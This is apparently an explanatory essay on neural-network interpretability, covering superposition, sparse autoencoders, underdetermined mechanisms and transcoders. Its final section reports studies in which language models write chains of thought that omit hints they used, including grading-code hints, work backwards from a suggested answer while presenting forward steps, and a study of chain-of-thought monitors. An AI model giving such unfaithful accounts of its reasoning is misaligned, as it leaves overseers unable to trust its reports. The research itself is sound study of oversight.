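# Explaining a neural network's features from its behaviour and from its internal activations

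## What is a feature of a neural network, and what can an explanation of it be based on?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the program does well on examples. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has billions of weights, and no programmer chose any of them. Engineers can inspect every number in such a model while it runs, but the numbers have no labels, so inspecting them is not enough to learn what the model has detected in a text or how it arrives at an answer. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to find this out. Much of its work concerns features, which are properties that a network represents internally, such as "this text is in French" or "this line of code contains a bug".

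A behaviour-based explanation infers what a feature is from the texts that the model receives and produces, while a representation-based explanation starts from the numbers inside the model. The two can disagree, and understanding how requires knowing where those numbers occur in the computation.

### From a sentence to the next word

Take the unfinished sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in a table of embeddings. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe the path from bottom to top as a "residual stream": each layer adds something to the vector at a token position and overwrites nothing. If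 $x_l$ is the vector at one position after layer $l$, then

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + a_{l+1} + m_{l+1}$$

where $a$ comes from the layer's attention component and $m$ from its MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "plays" can take in something from "Jordan". The MLP works on one position at a time and builds new properties out of those already there. In Sawant and Krejčí's example, one layer may detect "Michael Jordan", another "sport", and the combination may form a higher-level concept, a discussion about basketball.

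The vector $x_l$ at one layer and one token position is an activation. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding, $W_U$, turns the final activation into one score per token in the vocabulary. Apart from a rescaling step, a token's score is the dot product of the activation with that token's column of $W_U$, so an activation that points towards the column for "basketball" gives "basketball" a high score. The software converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. An outside observer sees only the tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each, a six-token prompt produces 192 activations, or nearly 800,000 numbers, before the next token is picked.

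### Features as directions

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a feature is a direction in activation space, which need not match any one of the 4,096 numbers. Most later work shares this assumption. If several features are present with strengths $s_1, s_2, \dots$ and have directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$, the activation is the sum $s_1v_1 + s_2v_2 + \dots$. The classic illustration comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The assumption restricts only the last step, from feature strengths to activation, which has to be a sum of this kind. The network can compute the strengths themselves from the text in any way, however complicated. Elhage and colleagues admit that they have no satisfactory definition of a feature, and they consider three working definitions without committing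 firmly to any.

A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but a language model seems to represent far more properties than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent the extra properties by using directions that are almost perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important ones. When each feature was usually absent, the network began to store more than two, with some interference between them.

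If the five directions are evenly spaced, 72 degrees apart, a single feature turned on at strength 1 measures 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along each of the two neighbouring directions, and −0.81 along the other two. Subtracting 0.31 and then setting negative values to zero (an operation called ReLU) leaves only the right feature. If two features that are not neighbours are both on at strength 1, each measures 0.19, which the same steps reduce to zero, while the feature between them measures 0.62 and survives. The network then recovers a feature that was absent and loses both that were present. These errors matter little when features are rare, because two features are seldom on together.

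Many neurons, the individual units in the middle of an MLP, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several things with no evident connection. The superposition hypothesis would explain this. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that polysemanticity and superposition are separate, because a neuron can respond to unrelated things for other reasons.

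### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of many overlapping directions, the obvious next step is to take the sums apart. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that learns to do this. In the notation of Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, it first encodes an activation $x$ and then decodes the result:

$$z = \sigma(xW_{enc} + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{dec} + b_{dec}$$

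The vector $z$ has many more entries than $x$, one for each feature in a learned dictionary, and the function $\sigma$ leaves most of them at zero. Each column of $W_{enc}$ determines which activations turn a feature on, and the corresponding row of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that the feature adds to the rebuilt activation $\hat{x}$. The properties that features represent are not specified in advance. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ while penalising the total strength of the active features, so the SAE learns to rebuild each activation from a few features.

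Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. There were features for brain science, for transit infrastructure and, most famously, for the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge feature also responded to text about the bridge in other languages and to pictures of it, although the SAE had trained only on text. The SAEs' reconstructions missed up to 35% of the variance in the activations, and about 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

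### The dispute over the right unit

Using an SAE means studying a second network in order to understand the first. Templeton and colleagues defended this indirect approach by comparing SAE features with neurons. For 82% of the SAE features they sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, and randomly chosen neurons were harder to interpret than randomly chosen features.

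*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, argues that the detour is mostly unnecessary. It claims that the famous examples of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron were misread, and that most neurons can be interpreted directly. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative values, counted separately) have one main function, and he calls his account a working hypothesis. Reactions were mixed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings.

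Firmer evidence came in November from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). On every run of one model, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron values they were studying, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also concede that some neurons are polysemantic. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons per token but a larger number. Within the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000, which makes the computation hard to follow even if each neuron is interpretable.

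Other results also favour neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred neurons are enough to control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that simple readouts draw on fewer units along a model's own axes than along randomly rotated ones, in every model tested. But the features of learned dictionaries still score as more interpretable than neurons on standard evaluations. Some of those features may be essentially the same as neurons, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues for transcoders, a relative of the SAE that imitates an MLP's computation. Most of the features that change when researchers retrain the dictionary from a different random start do not match neurons.

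Whether neurons or SAE features are the better unit is unsettled, but the choice changes the problem of explanation less than one might expect. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron adds its value times one fixed vector to the residual stream. An SAE feature likewise consists of a strength and a fixed vector, and in both cases someone still has to work out what the unit means.

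### What an explanation can rest on

The most accessible evidence is what the model writes, including its answers and any account it gives of its own reasoning. Such an account is still output, though it may read like a direct report of the model's internal workings. Older explanation tools such as LIME, which alters an input slightly and fits a simple formula to the changes in output, also rely on this kind of evidence. They can show which inputs a decision is sensitive to, but Sawant and Krejčí note that they do not explain how the model computes it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that a model's text may now contain less evidence of how it reasons, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

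Researchers usually explain a single feature by the texts that activate it. They run the model over a large corpus, record how strongly the feature activates at each token, and collect the passages with the highest values. They then ask a person or another language model what the passages have in common, and the answer is an input-side label. Templeton and colleagues checked some of their labels by having Claude 3 Opus grade about a thousand activating passages per feature. Strong activations fitted the labels well, but weaker ones occurred on related subjects, such as other San Francisco landmarks for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The researchers found it harder to measure whether a feature activates on every text that matches its label.

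A feature's effects can also support an output-side label, and researchers can study them by steering or ablation. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, $x' = x + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest recorded value, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. Ablation removes a feature's contribution. For an SAE feature $i$, Liu and Deng set $z_i = 0$ and leave everything else unchanged, which subtracts $z_i W_{dec}^{(i)}$ from the activation, so any later change is due to that feature. Ablation tests what a feature contributes on a text where it is active. Steering can also probe texts where the feature is inactive, but at ten times the natural maximum it shows what a direction can do to a model, which may differ from what it ordinarily does.

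One can also examine the vector or the weights without collecting any texts. Multiplying a feature's decoder row by the unembedding gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are the ones the feature directly promotes. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, tests whether a given property is present in them. More recent methods feed the activation to a language model trained to describe it.

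The distinction between behaviour and representation is not sharp. An input-side label begins with measured activations, which no outside observer could obtain, but all of its content comes from texts. The measurements only select the passages, and a reader then guesses their common theme. Liu and Deng call this kind of interpretation correlational for that reason. Steering also combines the two, since researchers intervene on the model's internals and then judge the result by what the model writes.

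A description of when a neuron activates can miss what the neuron does to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, or John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Someone who looked only at the activating texts would see computer security and scripture, and might well conclude that the neuron mixes unrelated topics.

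### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. A text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will tend to produce plausible explanations, but they may not be faithful. The paper suggests that when an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst outcome, because nothing about it gives people a reason to check it.

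A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet shows that a plausible label can be wrong. The feature responded strongly to a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program, so "spelling mistakes" would have been a plausible label. Templeton and colleagues found that it did not respond to the same misspelling in ordinary English but did respond to correctly spelled code that divides by zero, so "errors in code" fitted better. That label still described only the inputs that activate the feature, so they also changed the feature's activation to see how it affected the model's output. When they forced the feature on, the model produced an error message for a program that had no bug. When they pushed it far below zero, the model responded to a program with a bug by giving the output that the corrected program would have produced. The second label passed tests that the first would have failed, though Templeton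 and colleagues suspect that many other features also represent code errors, and they say that they lack a rigorous way to measure whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

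## Can two networks behave identically and still work differently inside?

The labels "spelling mistakes" and "errors in code" both fitted the program that contained "rihgt", and it took further tests to tell them apart. The same problem arises with whole networks, where it can remain however many inputs and outputs we test. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence does not settle which of several explanations is right.

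For neural networks, the argument starts with the input-output pairs available to an outside observer, including any account the model gives of its own reasoning. More than one internal mechanism could produce any given set of pairs. This is trivially true, because reordering the neurons in a layer, together with their weights, gives a different network with the same outputs, and nobody would want that difference explained. So the argument also needs a stronger premise, that some of the mechanisms that fit the pairs represent different properties between input and output. If that is true, the pairs alone cannot show which properties a network represents.

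### A worked example

Suppose that two inputs, $a$ and $b$, can each be 0 or 1, and that a network should output 1 when exactly one of them is on (a function known as XOR). Here are two networks that do this, each with two hidden units:

$$\text{A:}\quad h_1 = \text{ReLU}(a+b), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(a+b-1), \quad \text{output} = h_1 - 2h_2$$

$$\text{B:}\quad h_1 = \text{ReLU}(a-b), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(b-a), \quad \text{output} = h_1 + h_2$$

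| Input $(a, b)$ | Hidden units of A | Output of A | Hidden units of B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 4, 3 | −2 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Networks A and B give the same outputs on the four permitted inputs, but A represents a count and B represents which input is larger. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden values in A, so no probe of its hidden layer could recover which input was on. In B, (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the same hidden values, so no probe there could distinguish "neither" from "both". "It counts the inputs that are on" therefore describes A but not B, and we can't tell which network we are looking at from the first four rows of outputs.

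We can tell A and B apart by testing them on an input outside the permitted set, such as (2, 2), where A gives −2 and B gives 0. We can also ablate the second hidden unit, which changes A's answer on (1, 1) from 0 to 2 and B's answer on (0, 1) from 1 to 0.

The example may look contrived, but Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved a far more general result for two-layer linear networks. These multiply an input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ to get the hidden layer, then by $W_2$ to get the output. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

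$$(W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1)x = W_2W_1x$$

so one can change the hidden layer from $W_1x$ to $QW_1x$ without touching the output. Braun and colleagues worked out the full set of weights that solve a given task optimally, and found that the hidden layer can look like almost anything. In a task about placing items in a hierarchy, they picked optimal weights for which the items' hidden vectors trace the outline of an elephant.

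### Two ways of adding, or one?

A proof that such networks exist does not show that training ever produces them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for different mechanisms in networks trained on modular addition, where sums wrap around as hours do on a clock. The networks received two numbers, $a$ and $b$, from 0 to 58 and had to output $(a+b) \bmod 59$.

In the networks that they analysed most closely, the embeddings placed the numbers around circles, with number $t$ at angle $wt$, where $w = 2\pi k/59$ for some whole number $k$. There are at least two ways to continue from there. The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying components of the two vectors, something that attention makes possible. The "pizza" algorithm averages the vectors instead. The midpoint falls inside the circle, and all pairs with the same sum have midpoints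 on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The two algorithms give a candidate answer $c$ these scores:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos(w(a-b)/2)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Both scores are highest for the correct $c$. The extra factor in the pizza score is small when $a$ and $b$ lie almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and its direction is hard to determine. Networks make up for this by using several circles at once.

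Zhong and colleagues compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention they fixed to be uniform. When they isolated single circles in the uniform model, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. They also measured how much the correct answer's score depends on the difference between $a$ and $b$, on a scale from 0 (entirely) to 1 (not at all). The value was 0.17 for the uniform model and 0.85 for the standard one. As they increased the strength of attention from uniform to standard, trained networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, though all the networks they plotted answered every validation question correctly.

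These networks' scores differ even where their answers match, so strictly speaking they do not behave identically. An observer can notice the pattern from the scores but not from the answers alone. How much an observer can learn about a network's inner workings from its behaviour therefore depends on how much of the output they see.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that the clock and pizza models use different algorithms. They downloaded the original models and analysed whole groups of neurons together, whereas earlier studies had interpreted neurons and weights individually. In both models the neurons' values formed the same flat disc, with two dimensions capturing over 99% of the variance. The two designs were again almost indistinguishable across hundreds of newly trained networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues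 conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. Networks that receive the two embeddings side by side did form a different shape, a torus, although the disc is a linear projection of it.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes clocks, pizzas and simpler networks as versions of one procedure. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the groups together single out the correct one. The paper compares the differences between these networks to those between two programs that run the same search algorithm, one with a linked list and the other with a queue.

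So modular addition is a weaker example of two algorithms than it seemed in 2023. This does little to support the behavioural approach, because researchers corrected the earlier reading by examining the activations more closely. Two networks can also share an algorithm but differ in ways that the algorithm alone doesn't predict. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 with two versions of the same training method, one of which gave every neuron in a layer an equally strong learning signal. Both versions produced the same periodic algorithm. Ordinary training spread it over the equivalent of about 154 of the layer's 256 neurons, with 99.8% test accuracy, and the equalised version spread it over about 254, with 97.6%. The concentrated networks learned subtraction about twice as fast afterwards, largely by using neurons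 that had been nearly idle, while the distributed ones coped better when the researchers deleted neurons at random.

### The same skull, drawn differently

The outputs match more closely in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025), which uses small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and output its colour. Running such a network on every pixel draws a picture that is a complete record of the network's behaviour. One can draw each hidden neuron's activation in the same way.

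Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that draw skulls that look the same but whose hidden neurons produce different patterns. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked among mutated copies. For the second, they gave the same architecture random weights and trained it to reproduce the skull with stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the patterns are irregular and the two halves match only at the final layer. Varying a single weight in the evolved network could change the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas in the trained network it produced meaningless distortions.

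Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network computes the same regularity several times in separate pieces, and entangled because those pieces interfere with things that should be independent. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the phenomenon as a gap between observation and intervention, in which two representations can agree on every observed case but respond differently when someone changes them.

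Kumar and colleagues still found disorder when they looked at the principal components of the activations instead of the neurons, and when they varied the weights in random directions. These checks bear on the possibility that the trained network represents the symmetry along directions that no single neuron matches. It is unclear how far the result generalises, because it rests on three pictures, compared largely by eye, and because Picbreeder's visitors had spent generations choosing among mutations, which could well favour networks that still produce coherent images after mutation. The evidence for language models is even weaker. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but got the same sum wrong three times with chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests separate mechanisms for a single skill. Kumar and colleagues accept that such inconsistencies may disappear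 in larger models, but they argue that the underlying fracture could remain.

### What narrows the candidates

Nobody has to stop at four inputs, and a defender of behavioural methods can fairly say that the example above made things too easy by forbidding (2, 2). Wider inputs do eliminate many candidates, but they need not eliminate all but one. Take a network C that passes its inputs straight through to the output and adds one hidden unit:

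$$\text{C:}\quad \text{output} = 2\,\text{ReLU}(a-b) - a + b$$

This equals the output of B for all real numbers $a$ and $b$, so no input can distinguish the two networks. Ablation can distinguish them, because removing ReLU$(a-b)$ on the input (1, 0) leaves 0 in B and −1 in C. But ablating a hidden unit means intervening inside the network, so behaviour alone is not enough to tell them apart.

Training also narrows the range of solutions, since it does not pick at random among the weights that would work. In the linear networks that Braun and colleagues studied, the solutions with the smallest weights all arrange the inputs in the same way relative to one another, apart from rotations and reflections, and this arrangement reflects the task. Networks that keep working when their weights are slightly perturbed must also have task-specific representations. Good generalisation and robustness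 to noisy inputs, the two properties an outside observer could check, do not guarantee such representations.

### Explanations from the inside can tie as well

Even with full access to a network's internals, more than one explanation of how it works can fit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively, beginning with one that computes XOR using two hidden layers of three neurons each. They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that can still compute XOR with everything else removed. They found 85 that did so perfectly, and the neurons in each could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average.

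They then worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could implement each algorithm's intermediate steps. To test each placement of steps onto neurons, they transplanted a neuron's value from one run into another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 placements that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

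Network A shows how such ties come about. Instead of reading its first hidden unit as a count, one could read it as "at least one input is on" and the second unit as "both are on", so that the network computes "at least one, and not both". Transplanting the first unit's value from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) changes the output from 1 to 2. The count reading predicts this change and the logical reading predicts none, so the test favours the count reading if the experimenter compares exact outputs. If the experimenter instead scores outputs as "yes" when they exceed one half and "no" otherwise, a choice most people would hardly notice making, the logical reading also passes this transplant and every other one.

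When Méloux and colleagues went from two to five neurons per hidden layer, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. The number is high partly because the test is lenient. A circuit passes if it gives the right answers by itself, whatever the discarded neurons were doing in the full network. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would also account for those neurons. They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique, since physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities and predict the same results. Several working explanations may be fine for someone who only wants to predict or control a model, but they are a problem for someone who wants to know whether it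 represents a particular thing, because they imply different answers to that question.

Nobody can enumerate the alternatives in larger models, but there are signs of the same problem. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) points out that two networks can match on the usual scores for comparing representations, which measure how similarly they arrange the same inputs, and still have quite different internal circuits. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that SAE features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity, and that a single ablation result can fit several accounts of what a component does. For example, other parts of the model may compensate for the missing component, so the measured effect is partly due to them. Hu and colleagues recommend committing to a specific operation in advance and deriving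 what should change downstream, when it should change, and what should stay the same. They also treat the choice of unit, whether neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis to revise. Their procedure can rule out many more explanations than ablation alone, but it may still leave more than one.

### When the explanation is of a substitute

*Circuit Tracing* describes a popular method that builds a "replacement model", in which transcoders stand in for a language model's MLPs because the transcoders' features are easier to interpret. Even if the transcoders match the MLPs' outputs, they may compute them differently, so the problem with comparing whole networks by their behaviour also applies to parts of a model.

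In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) built a case where a transcoder trained to imitate a network learned a mechanism the network lacks. The network computes the absolute values of many numbers at once, each as ReLU$(x)$ + ReLU$(-x)$, which is network B with $x = a-b$. When one particular input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature that recognised this input and produced its output directly. It memorised the input because training rewards it for using few features at a time. In this toy case, adding a penalty for responding differently from the original network to small changes in the input removed the memorising feature. Olah presents the note as preliminary and doubts that matching these responses perfectly would be desirable in real models, where superposition blurs them.

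Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later layers, can also reproduce a network's outputs while misrepresenting its internal steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a two-layer network with hand-set weights to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer computes the intermediate values for the two XORs, and the second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 inputs reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without activating any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table from inputs to final answers, so the circuit it implied had one step where the network has two. Cutting the connection between the layers breaks the original network, which confirms that the missing step is real. The evidence from language models is similar but indirect. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of a cross-layer transcoder's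 contributions to the model's top prediction came from the first two layers, while with ordinary transcoders the contributions built up evenly with depth.

In the comments on the LessWrong post about this work, one reader proposed trying inputs other than the 16 binary ones. The reader cared about unfaithful circuits only when they lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The reply was that two different methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers.

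Researchers check whether a replacement model works like the original by intervening on the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) discusses the best-known case, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The replacement model pointed to an intermediate step, "Texas". When researchers swapped the Texas feature for a California one in the original model, it answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". A replacement that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that don't appear, so this result is considerable evidence for the intermediate step. Šekrst and Geld think such tests reduce the risk of misrepresentation without removing it, because the features the researchers manipulated still belong to the transcoder.

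## Do language models describe their own reasoning correctly?

Researchers needed a trained replacement model and an intervention to establish that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses "Texas" as an intermediate step in reaching "Austin". It would be far quicker to ask the model how it found the answer, and it would probably reply, correctly, that Dallas is in Texas. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. This text does not necessarily describe what happens inside the model, although it can easily be read that way.

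In 2025, when Anthropic announced the research that included the Dallas case, it argued that people can learn only so much by talking to a model, since even neuroscientists do not know all the details of how their own brains work. A model's account of itself can therefore be wrong without any intention to deceive. Checking the account requires independent evidence of what the model did.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

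Anthropic's researchers found such evidence for a simple sum. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced which transcoder features contributed to the answer. To learn what each feature responds to, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the feature's activity on a grid, with one number along each axis. A feature for sums of a certain size appears as a diagonal band, and one for last digits appears as a regular pattern of dots. For these sums, the plot shows exactly when the feature is active, so researchers don't have to guess from a few examples.

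The model worked on the sum in two ways at once. Some features respond to the approximate size of the numbers and activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which leads to "the sum is near 92". Other features respond only to the final digits, 6 and 9. They activate a "lookup table" feature for that pair of digits, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two results favour 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

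The researchers then tested this account on the model itself by reversing the sign of selected features. Suppressing the last-digit features of the inputs shut down the last-digit pathway and left the rough estimate mostly intact, while suppressing the size features had the opposite effect. With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. The pattern is not perfect, since suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the expected 92.

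The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also helps outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

When the researchers asked the model in words for the sum and then how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They found no sign that the model had used this method, which is the one taught in schools. The features behind the answer were the same as for the shorter prompt. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add by whatever means made its predictions more accurate.

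The reply is partly right, since the model does use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. "How did you get that?" can also be a request for a justification, and the school method provides one. The replacement model also had a reconstruction error of about a fifth, so it could have missed a faint carrying mechanism. But the interventions give good reason to think that the model relies heavily on the rough estimate, which the reply omits.

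A model sometimes writes the same steps whether or not it carried them out, and a reader then cannot tell from the text whether it did. The researchers asked the model to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down. It wrote that the root is 0.8 and the answer 4, and its features showed that it had computed a square root. They then replaced the root with the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot work out directly, and mentioned that they had got 4 by hand. The model again wrote 0.8 and then 4, although the cosine is about 0.76 and the correct answer is 3. Its features showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5 to get 0.8.

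### Hints that the explanation leaves out

Tracing features requires access to a model's internals and a lot of work on each prompt. An easier test requires only control of the prompt. The experimenter adds something that changes the model's answer and checks whether it appears in the model's explanation.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 kinds of reasoning problem. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). In another, the user suggested a randomly chosen answer. These changes lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points.

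In one problem, the model had to judge whether it is plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Under normal conditions, the model wrote that Rooney plays soccer and that soccer pitches have an 18-yard box. After a series of examples that all had the answer (A), it wrote that "eighteen" probably belongs to American football or golf, and chose (A), "implausible". Turpin and colleagues reviewed 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

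People do something similar. In a study that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They gave reasons such as the quality of the fabric, and almost all of them denied that position had influenced their choice. Šekrst and Geld say that in both cases we take words that accompany a process as a report on that process. They add that language models have learned through training to produce such words alongside the process.

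The models in Turpin's study wrote brief explanations because the prompt told them to. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, whose developers had trained them to reason at length. Chen and colleagues asked each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint at a particular answer. Some hints were innocent, such as a user's opinion. Others contained the grading code, or a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer.

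The researchers kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. Some of these switches would have happened anyway, because a model's answers vary from run to run, so they estimated the proportion that were due to the hint:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{q}{(n-2)\,p}$$

Here $p$ is how often the model switches to the hinted answer, $q$ is how often it switches to any other answer, and $n$ is the number of options. Excluding the original and hinted answers leaves $n-2$ options that the model could switch to only by chance, so $q/(n-2)$ estimates how often it switches to the hinted answer by chance. Suppose there are four options, and the model switches to the hinted one on 30% of questions and to the other two on 6% in total. Chance then accounts for 3 of the 30 percentage points, so $\alpha$ is 0.9. If the model mentions the hint in 25% of the cases where it switches to the hinted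 answer, the corrected rate is 25% divided by 0.9, or about 28%.

On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and R1 did so in 39%. For hints that involved grading code or unauthorised access, the rates were 20% and 29%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. Chen and colleagues also trained a model in settings that rewarded following a hint to a wrong answer. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of six settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

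These models are now several generations old, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Researchers have also changed what they measure. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study presented at the ICML conference in 2026, still uses the hint design for one of its three types of test. The other two test whether a monitor reading the text can tell how the model went about a task, and whether it can detect some property of the result. The score is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it correctly passes, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test sets in April 2026, along with a new way to keep random variation between runs from distorting the hint tests.

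OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that most frontier reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, a better result than the early hint experiments might suggest. In almost every setting, a monitor did substantially better with the chain of thought than with actions and final outputs alone. Models were usually easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, but it used more computation.

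A good score here does not mean that the text describes the model's reasoning faithfully. *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that faithfulness is unnecessary for most practical purposes, and that an observer only needs to be able to identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. That standard is reasonable for a monitor but too low for someone who wants to know what a model represents, because a chain of thought could reveal that a model is about to cheat and still misdescribe the calculation behind its answer.

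### When the model needs the text

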